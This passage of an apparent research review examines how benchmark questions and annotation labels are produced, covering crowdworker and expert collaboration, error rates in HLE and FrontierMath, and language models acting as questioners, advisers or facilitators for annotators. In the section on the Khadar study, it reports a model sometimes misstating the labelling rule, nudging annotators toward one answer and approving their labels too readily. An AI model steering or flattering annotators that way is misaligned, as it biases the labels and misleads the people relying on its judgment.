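- It separates stronger models from weaker ones more clearly.
- Its scores are closer to how well models do in real use. Wikibench aimed for this, and its labels reversed the ranking of two models.

A set can look better on one of these measures because it is worse on another. Suppose a model solves half of the sound questions and never matches a wrong reference answer. It scores 40% on a set of 100 questions with 20 wrong reference answers, and 47.5% on a set of 100 with 5. The first set looks harder only because it contains more mistakes, so a fair comparison of difficulty must exclude the faulty questions.

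### Linguists in a chatroom

Two controlled studies from 2021 varied the help that paid writers received. Their designs are still useful, but their results are mainly of historical interest because both studies predate capable chatbots and measured difficulty with models that are now obsolete.

Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, had 99 Mechanical Turk workers write statements about short texts over five rounds, each lasting a week. For each text, a worker wrote one statement that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Such statements often contain accidental clues to their labels. If writers keep using negations in the incorrect ones, for example, a model can guess the label from the statement alone.

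One group received only the basic instructions. For a second group, linguists examined each week's work, banned words that gave away the label, and paid small bonuses for challenges such as writing a statement that shared no content words with the text. A third group had the same guidance and a chatroom, where the linguists answered questions and posted inventive examples from earlier rounds.

By the end, a model trained on an older dataset of the same type labelled 87% of the first group's statements correctly, 82% of the second group's and 84% of the third's. The linguists' guidance made the test harder, but Parrish and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the chatroom. Guidance alone raised the cost per example by 31%, and guidance with the chatroom raised it by 59%.

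In the first week, before the linguists had introduced any restrictions, the model already scored differently across the three groups, at 84%, 82% and 86%. By the end of the study, its score had risen three points for the first group, stayed level for the second and fallen two points for the third. By this measure of change, the chatroom group did slightly better than the group with guidance alone, but differences this small could reflect which writers were in each group.

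The chatroom mainly connected writers with linguists. The number of active writers fell from 23 in the first round to 16 in the fourth, although the researchers paid participants. The study is therefore weak evidence about how writers can help each other.

### Feedback from fellow workers

Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, tested the role of peers more directly. They randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to four ways of writing multiple-choice questions about a passage. One group only wrote questions, and another also had to explain the reasoning behind each one. The other two groups took a tutorial and then completed three practice rounds. After each round, writers received feedback and only the best 80% continued.

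In one of these two groups, experts graded at least four of each writer's questions in every practice round. In the other, experts graded the first round, then promoted the best fifth of the writers to grade the next two. Each of the four groups ended up with about 1,500 questions.

The researchers measured difficulty as the gap between people's accuracy and a model's, in percentage points. The gaps below are for questions on which all the annotators who checked them agreed:

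| Writers' help | Gap with RoBERTa | Gap with UnifiedQA | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 2.9 | $1.75 |
| Had to explain each question | 5.5 | 2.9 | $2.00 |
| Feedback from fellow workers | 9.7 | 1.4 | $5.00 |
| Feedback from experts | 13.9 | 6.7 | $3.76 |

Expert feedback produced the largest gap with both models. Feedback from fellow workers widened the gap with one model and narrowed it with the other. It also cost more, because five workers graded each question, although the last row leaves out the experts' own time, which would add about 50 cents. The workers graded less consistently than the experts (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 versus 0.65). In the group with worker feedback, the questions became harder mostly after the first practice round, the only one that experts had graded.

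The advantage of expert feedback depends partly on which questions are included. Annotators agreed unanimously on 58% of the questions written with expert feedback, compared with 71% of those written without help. When Nangia and colleagues included the questions on which annotators disagreed, UnifiedQA's gap was 3.0 points with expert feedback and 3.3 without help. About 15% of the harder questions were generic, such as "Which of the following is true?", compared with 3% of those written without help.

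Feedback may not have been the main cause. Only a fifth of the people who finished the tutorial reached the final round, so the experts may have picked good writers more than they improved them. The fellow workers only graded. Writers couldn't reply to a criticism or work on a question with the person who criticized it, so the study compares two kinds of grader and doesn't show whether people write better questions together.

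### Five-minute reviews in Humanity's Last Exam

Tests for current models need questions that crowdworkers can't write, and the experts who write them usually rely on peers to check their work. For GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level science questions, a second expert answered each question and commented on it, the writer revised it, and another expert then tried the new version.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is larger, with 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors in 50 countries. Leading models first had to fail each question. One to three reviewers with graduate degrees then suggested improvements, and in a second round organisers and reviewers chose which questions to include. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper.

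The first step makes mistakes much more common among the questions that reviewers see. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 defeated the models. If 5% of the attempts had a wrong reference answer, and no model gave the same wrong answer, these 3,500 would make up 27% of the questions sent for review. Yet the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. Reviewers could judge whether a question was clear and followed the rules, but they often could not tell whether its answer was right.

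The organisers later recruited students and other experts to check samples thoroughly, and let the original authors respond. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public questions. In a sample on biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%, and it would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of the evidence needed to confirm the answer, such as a decades-old paper. Sharing such evidence helps with a hidden profile. But the drop from 25% to 18% doesn't measure the effect of sharing it, because requiring more than one objection flags fewer questions even if reviewers exchange no evidence.

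A team at Alibaba then checked the whole set in *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classified 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong.

These figures look much worse than the organisers' 15.4%, partly because the two audits used different standards. Zhai and colleagues accepted a question unchanged only if they saw no serious risk of ambiguity, and they counted errors of notation as faults, as well as wrong answers. A question they marked uncertain may also be sound. Human experts made the final decisions, but models helped find suspect questions and propose repairs, which could have biased some corrections towards the models' own answers. Even so, gains of 30 to 40 points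 suggest that many of the original faults were real and had survived two rounds of peer review.

### FrontierMath and the meeting in Berkeley

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that can take a specialist hours or days to solve. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) report that more than 60 mathematicians contributed, and that other experts checked each problem for mistakes, ambiguity and easily guessed answers. When the organisers had a random sample reviewed a second time, about 1 in 20 problems needed correction.

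That estimate was far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The 2024 estimate was for an earlier version of the set, and the two reviews may have counted different kinds of fault. But the gap is so wide that the second human reviewers probably missed many errors too. A mathematician who follows a colleague's written solution can easily accept the same false step, and few have days to spare to solve the problem from scratch.

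The hardest problems, called Tier 4, involved more contact between writers. In May 2025, thirty mathematicians met in Berkeley for two days to complete the set. Epoch AI asked each of them to prepare a problem beforehand, then work with colleagues from nearby fields to make it harder for models. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports that they worked in groups of six and tried their problems on OpenAI's o4-mini. Each problem the model couldn't solve earned its author $7,500. One participant watched the model solve what he considered a good PhD-level problem in about ten minutes. A contributor told Research in Poland (2025) that the groups discarded many proposals. By the end of the weekend, they had ten questions that the model couldn't answer.

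The corrections allow a rough comparison between Tier 4 and the rest of the set:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems before the update | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% |

The five-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about seven points, so it is not evidence that the extra contact reduced errors. The contact may still have reduced them, because longer and harder problems offer more chances for a mistake, which could hide the improvement. Tier 4 also includes problems written before the meeting, so the table cannot isolate the meeting's effect.

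The meeting produced difficult problems, but participants could test every draft on a model immediately and had a large reward for writing problems it couldn't solve. Either could explain the difficulty without collaboration. The problems also didn't stay difficult. In September 2025, models had solved four of the 50 Tier 4 problems, according to Research in Poland. A year later, GPT-6 Astra solved the last one that no model had solved before, as henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

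### Mixed groups in Leipzig

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes a project with more interaction between writers. In spring 2026, 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions, mostly during a three-day workshop that 35 of them attended. On the first day, participants worked in groups of two to four that mixed people from different fields, and the organisers reshuffled the groups each day. On the last day, participants solved and reviewed each other's questions. A question qualified only if at most three of five models answered it correctly.

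All contributors could see every question, along with the models' answers and solutions. In several cases this led to discussions that fixed errors, some of them major. Writing out a full solution also exposed mistakes, but an author can do that alone. A language model then reviewed the questions and flagged 16 possible problems, after which authors revised 12 questions and the project dropped three. Later test runs led to four more corrected answers, three of which changed to the answer that GPT-5.5 Pro had given. Peers caught some errors and missed others, but Stump and colleagues do not count the errors that peers caught, so the share is unknown.

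Mixing people from different fields did not produce an even spread of topics. Of the 100 questions, 36 involved algebraic geometry, three number theory and one probability. Coverage probably depended more on whom the organisers invited than on how participants worked together.

The questions separated models well at first. In May the best of the five current models solved 44 in a single attempt and the weakest solved six. In September, with web search and code execution switched on, the five best of nine configurations solved between 86 and 91. All nine solved 31 of the questions and all nine failed four, so the other 65 separated at least one configuration from another. Only one question has gone unsolved in every round of testing. The questions had been public since June, so some newer models may have been trained on them. Stump and colleagues conclude that they can no longer learn much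 about the very best models from exercises based on published research, though such exercises remain informative for others.

### Looking for a model's failures in teams

Some test items come from red-teaming, in which people or programs look for inputs that make a model behave harmfully. Teams can divide up the topics and build on each other's discoveries, but they may also keep producing variants of the first success. If a team reports 40 failures and 25 of them are variants of the same problem, it has found only 16 distinct problems. Three people working separately could find more distinct problems with fewer reports. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 exercises with human participants and 190 automated methods, and list 13 ways they differ. Some exercises bring people together at one event, while others give them small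 tasks to do in their own time. The time allowed ranges from 30 minutes to two weeks, and participants range from members of the public to licensed professionals. If a team exercise found more failures than a solo one, the cause could be more time, greater expertise or different instructions. To learn whether teamwork helps, researchers would have to hold these conditions fixed and count distinct failures.

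### A controlled test of group writing

None of the expert projects had the same experts also write questions alone for comparison, so neither the high error rates nor the difficulty of the questions shows whether collaboration helped. Solo writers might have made even more mistakes.

An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning experts from one field to write questions alone, to write alone and exchange written comments, or to write in teams of three. The second group would show whether any benefit came from having a colleague check the work or from developing the idea together. Everyone would have the same amount of time, pay and models to test drafts on. Nangia and colleagues' study is a good template because it assigned writers at random, collected all the sets in parallel and shuffled the questions together before annotators checked them.

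The checks would have to be blind. Outside experts who did not know how a question was written would solve it before seeing the reference answer, with enough time to do so properly. The researchers would then measure difficulty only on the valid questions, using models that no writer had tested questions on. Otherwise, one condition might look better only because its writers had adapted their questions to a particular model's weaknesses.

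Judges would measure overlap by grouping questions that depend on the same idea and counting the distinct ideas in each set. Teams might cover fewer ideas, because one member's suggestion can steer the other two. They might also cover more, because, unlike three people writing alone, they would notice when two members were writing the same question.

The researchers should also compare the hours of work per valid question. Suppose three people have ten hours each. As a team they write six questions, all valid, so each valid question takes five hours. Working alone they write nine, of which seven are valid, so each valid question takes about 4.3 hours. Working alone is then more productive, but only if finding the two bad questions takes less than about five hours in total. If the problems take days to solve, finding the bad ones would take far longer than that, and the team would be the better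 choice.

Such an experiment would need many experts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in faulty questions from 20% to 10%, each condition would need about 200 independent questions. But questions from the same team are not independent, because its members share habits and blind spots. If each team wrote ten questions and their faults had a correlation of 0.1, the team condition would need 1.9 times as many questions, or about 380. That condition alone would take 38 teams of three, or 114 people, compared with 30 at the Berkeley meeting and 35 at the Leipzig workshop.

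Organisers of a similar meeting could run a cheaper study by asking participants to bring a problem prepared in advance, as those in Berkeley had to, and saving each draft. Judges who don't know which version is which could then compare the draft with the final version. Some authors would also need to spend the same two days revising their drafts alone, for comparison.

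## Can a language model take the place of a human peer?

Live discussion is hard to organise because it needs several people online at the same time. In Schaekermann and colleagues' study of sarcasm and relation disputes, annotators had to wait between stages for the rest of the group, and about a fifth dropped out. A language model is available whenever an annotator is and can hold many conversations at once.

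A model can take part as a questioner, an adviser or a facilitator. A questioner asks an annotator to defend a label but gives no answer of its own. An adviser gives an answer, usually with a reason. A facilitator manages a discussion between people, for example by summarising it or inviting a quiet member to speak.

### A questioner that gives no answer

Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, tested Claude 3 Haiku as a questioner in exchanges modelled on Socratic dialogue. An annotator first labels an item alone and states how sure they are. The model then asks which parts of the text support the label and why. If the reasoning has a gap or a contradiction, the model asks the annotator to revise the claim and defend it again. Otherwise it encourages the annotator to confirm the label. The annotator then labels the item again, this time with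 the option of "not sure". The researchers told the model to stay impartial and use no outside knowledge, since its training data might reveal where a person had lived.

One annotator called a product review sarcastic because of its title, "Love at First Sip? Not". The model's follow-up question was whether the label would change if the title were "Didn't Like This At All". The annotator said it would, because the wordplay made the review sarcastic. A question like this reveals the annotator's criterion for sarcasm without telling them what it should be.

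The 133 participants each discussed one review and one sentence about where somebody had lived or died. Both sets of texts came from the 2018 study by Schaekermann and colleagues, and Khadar and colleagues used its human discussions as a benchmark:

| | Questioning by a model | Human discussion (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm labels changed | 6.2% | 11.4% |
| Relation labels changed | 23.9% | 7.6% |
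| Relation accuracy before | 53.5% | 47.2% |
| Relation accuracy after | 64.8% | 48.9% |
| "Very sure" before | 57.5% | 65.7% |
| "Very sure" after | 85.3% | 66.4% |

The difference in changed sarcasm labels is not statistically significant. The accuracy figures for the model cover only 71 labels, on 21 sentences with a known answer. Of those labels, 38 were correct before the dialogue and 46 afterwards.

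The comparison with human discussion is weak. The two studies recruited people from different platforms, seven years apart, and the earlier participants labelled ten texts each instead of two. The 2018 figures also include some labels that nobody discussed, because the annotators had not disagreed enough to need a discussion. Annotators had little reason to change those labels, so including them makes human discussion look less effective than it was. Khadar and colleagues also had no group of annotators who each reconsidered their labels alone.

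Another doubt is that annotators shifted towards the answer "not expressed". They said that a sentence expressed the relation in 43 of the 71 cases before the dialogue and in 33 afterwards. "Not expressed" was the right answer in 45 cases, so anything that pushed people towards it would probably have raised accuracy. Always giving that answer would have scored 63.4%, almost as much as the annotators scored after the dialogue. The model sometimes pushed people that way. In some chats it gave annotators the wrong rule, that the text had to state the relation explicitly, and in one it described "not expressed" as the more accurate label. Khadar and colleagues describe serious failures as rare, and say that the model corrected misunderstandings of the task more often than it caused them. Even so, it is impossible to tell from the scores whether annotators reasoned better or just shifted towards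 one answer.

The rise in confidence is hard to interpret too, because the model's most common type of message approved the annotator's label. Some participants noticed how easily it gave in. One called it "an echo chamber", and another said people could "steam roll the AI".

Annotators spent 15.4 minutes on average labelling and discussing two texts with the model, or nearly eight minutes each. In the 2018 study, the four stages took about an hour of work for ten texts, or about six minutes each. Using a model removed the waiting and the need to match people up, but it did not make each text quicker to label.

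### Advisers that give answers

A model acting as an adviser can point out labels that an annotator has missed. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from what they write, a model found several, including "vegetarian" for an Italian speaker who complained that something didn't look vegetarian. But *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) cites research in which a model's incorrect suggestions lowered annotators' accuracy. Adding explanations may not help annotators tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. According to research cited in *Is That Clear?* (2026), explanations can make people more willing to accept both.

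Asking several advisers might expose such mistakes. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people one, three or five AI advisers. Each participant made 50 predictions of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. Participants answered alone, read each adviser's prediction and reasons, and then answered again. The study had 348 participants, including 88 in a follow-up experiment.

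On the income task, final accuracy averaged 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, median accuracy rose from 64% with one adviser to 68% with three. Both differences are statistically significant. The number of advisers made no reliable difference on the reoffending task, and five advisers were not reliably better than one on any task. Each adviser was right 70% of the time, so people with a single adviser did no better on income than the adviser would have alone, and did worse on dating.

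Whether the advisers agreed had a much larger effect on what people did. These figures are for panels of three:

| | Advisers unanimous | Advisers split two to one |
|---|---|---|
| **Switched to the majority's answer after first disagreeing** | | |
| Income | 84% | 44% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% |
| **Kept a correct answer when the majority was wrong** | | |
| Income | 21% | 60% |
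| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

Following a unanimous panel is often sensible, because unanimous advisers were more often right. But when all the advisers were wrong on the income task, people gave up a correct answer about four times in five, compared with two times in five when one adviser dissented. Participants reported little pressure from the advisers, with average ratings between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6 for panels of three and five. This suggests that most treated the agreement as evidence, although a few wrote that they felt they had to go along with the majority. In the follow-up experiment, giving the advisers names, faces and a conversational tone changed neither accuracy nor how often people followed them.

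With five advisers, people became more accurate when one adviser dissented, but not when the advisers split three to two, which some people found confusing.

The advisers were decision trees, a simple kind of statistical model, and GPT-4o only put their reasons into words. The tasks also involved making predictions that discussion could not prove right or wrong. A language model that can quote the relevant guideline might correct more mistakes, but it might also be more persuasive when it is wrong.

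### A facilitator for a human group

A facilitator who doesn't know the answer can still help people share what they know. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* with a hidden profile task, in which the facts that point to the right answer are spread across the group. Groups of three chose between candidates for a university post. Each person saw six ratings per candidate, four that everybody had and two that nobody else had. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, and each person's own information pointed to a different candidate.

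The experiment assigned 138 groups, with 414 people in total, to three conditions of 46 groups each. In the first, people chatted without help. In the second, GPT-5 posted messages to the whole group, and in the third, it wrote to each member privately. After each new message, the system scored three possible responses from 0 to 100: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, or a devil's-advocate challenge to an early favourite. It sent the highest-scoring response only if the score was above 70. The model could read the conversation but not the candidates' ratings.

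All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 unaided groups (32.6%) and in 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) in each facilitated condition. Groups with a shared facilitator also revealed more of the six private facts about the best candidate than unaided groups did, averaging 2.3 compared with 1.7. Groups with private facilitators averaged 1.9, which was not reliably different from the unaided groups.

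The randomised experiment found a large improvement, but its measure counts a group as wrong if one member chose the wrong candidate. Facilitated groups were also much more likely to agree unanimously on a candidate, whether right or wrong. Some of the gain may therefore have come from groups that went from two correct votes to three, which a majority vote would have counted as correct without a facilitator. The experiment also had no comparison with a human facilitator or a simple alternative, such as a fixed reminder to share private information. Córdova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model increased information sharing but did not reliably improve decisions.

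Labelling projects could use a facilitator when annotators have different evidence, for example because one has checked a source or knows the dialect. Once the group had pooled its facts, it could find the best candidate by counting, but counting cannot settle whether a joke is offensive. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether facilitation helps when there is no correct answer. A facilitator in a labelling project would also usually see the item, or enough of it in the chat, that its summaries could favour one side.

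### Groups that include models

A project could also add models to a discussion as ordinary members. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, using a game in which randomly paired players repeatedly described the same abstract shape and saw each other's wording. Groups tended to settle on a shared description over 40 rounds. The final descriptions were 8% more alike than in all-human groups when one player in eight was a model, but 23% less alike when a third were models and 14.5% less alike when half were. Agreement recovered when three quarters were models.

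By then the group was agreeing on the models' way of describing the shapes. In groups with few models, 80% of expressions compared the shape to something familiar, such as a sitting rabbit, but only 5% did in groups with mostly models, where players listed triangles and squares instead. The game has no correct description, and a weaker model disrupted agreement much less, so the exact proportions may not apply elsewhere. But annotators who write guidelines together also have to settle on shared concepts, and no one could tell from high agreement whose concepts they had adopted.

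Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues went further and replaced every human peer with a model in the study of three-model groups described earlier. In the groups that mixed models from different companies, each model gave an answer and a short reason, then exchanged messages of about seven words for up to ten rounds until the group agreed. When estimating the number of disks in a jar, these groups' agreed answers were typically wrong by a factor of about 2.5, compared with 2.8 for the average of the same models' first answers. Letting the models see each other's numbers without discussion also helped, but less.

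The models also forecast 44 results of the 2026 football World Cup before the matches took place, so they could not have memorised the answers. The groups' forecasts were more accurate than the average of their members' separate forecasts, and statistically indistinguishable from the prices on Polymarket, a betting market. But Google's model alone was more accurate than the mixed groups.

An annotator and a model may make different mistakes, as models from different companies do, so they could correct each other. But if every annotator in a project talks to the same model, that model influences all of their labels.

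### When a model shapes the labels used to score it

Wrong reference labels do the most damage when they match one model's mistakes, as they do when annotators accept mistakes from a model that advises them. That model and others that make similar mistakes are then rewarded for them, while a model that gives the right answer loses points.

Suppose model A advises the annotators on a test of 1,000 items with two possible answers. A is wrong on 100 items. The annotators would have labelled everything correctly on their own, but they accept 40 of A's mistakes. Model B comes from the same family and is also wrong on 100 items, 70 of which A also gets wrong. Model C is better, with 80 mistakes, and shares only 10 of them with A. If the 40 accepted mistakes are typical of A's mistakes, B shares 28 of them and C shares four:

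| Model | True accuracy | Score if annotators accept 40 of A's mistakes | Score if they accept 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 94.0% | 91.0% |
| B | 90% | 91.6% | 90.4% |
| C | 92% | 88.8% | 91.2% |

C drops from first place to last. It gains four points for its shared mistakes but loses 36 on items it got right, so its score is 920 − 36 + 4 = 888 out of 1,000. In this example, A overtakes C once annotators accept 12 of A's mistakes, which is 1.2% of the labels.

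*Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that language models agreed more with each other than with human annotators. Schroeder and colleagues, who found that GPT-4's score rose after annotators saw its suggestions, also scored a Llama model. Its F1 score was 0.44 against labels from unaided annotators but 0.62 against GPT-4's own labels, so labels that moved towards GPT-4's would probably have favoured Llama as well. The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. Annotators who saw them found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 19 excerpts, compared with four for unaided annotators.

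Expertise may not protect annotators from being swayed by a model's suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts' labels matched a model's 43.9% of the time when the experts worked unaided and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. Checks based on agreement would not necessarily reveal this influence, as *JABER* (2026) points out. If a project then uses the affected labels to train or calibrate an AI judge, the errors compound, as *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) warns.

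A related problem may arise even when the labels are older than the model. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a classifier's help. The classifier had been trained on labels from the same public collection as the X-rays. The students' accuracy against that collection's labels rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with help. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images again and judged 23 of them too borderline to call. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be due to chance. The students may have looked better partly because the classifier led them to label X-rays the way the collection does. But a gain is also harder to detect on 27 images than on 50, and the new graders often disagreed before they conferred.

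### Does withholding the answer help?

Supporters of the questioner can reply that annotators cannot copy an answer they never see. In the example above, if questioning reduced accepted mistakes from 40 to 10, C would return to first place, but by only 0.2 points.

A questioner can still reveal an opinion through what it challenges and what it accepts. If it asks for more evidence whenever an annotator says "expressed" but immediately accepts "not expressed", the annotator will soon learn which answer ends the conversation. No study appears to have measured how much of a model's error passes into labels this way. Khadar and colleagues did not compare the annotators' changes with the labels that Claude 3 Haiku would have given, but they could get a rough answer by having it label the 80 texts and counting how often annotators moved towards its labels.

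A proper test would record the model's labels in advance, then randomly assign annotators to review their own labels with the model as a questioner, with the model as an adviser, or alone. The most important items are those with a checkable answer that the model gets wrong. On these items, the test would compare how often annotators switch to the model's wrong answer in each condition, to show how much error the model introduces in each role beyond what occurs when annotators review alone.

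*WhoSaidIt* showed annotators the model's output only after they had given their own labels. This records what people thought before the model could influence them, but it protects the reference labels only if the project uses those first answers or checks each later change. A project could also avoid scoring the model that took part in the labelling, though similar models would still have some of its advantage.

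Questioning can also put uneven pressure on annotators. If a project sends only disputed labels to the model, people with minority views will have to defend their labels more often, and will earn less for their time unless the project pays for the extra work. Khadar and colleagues suggest giving every annotator the same chance of being questioned. They also warn that a model may challenge a legitimate view because its training data seldom included it. Labels that reflect such views are the ones perspectivists most want to keep.
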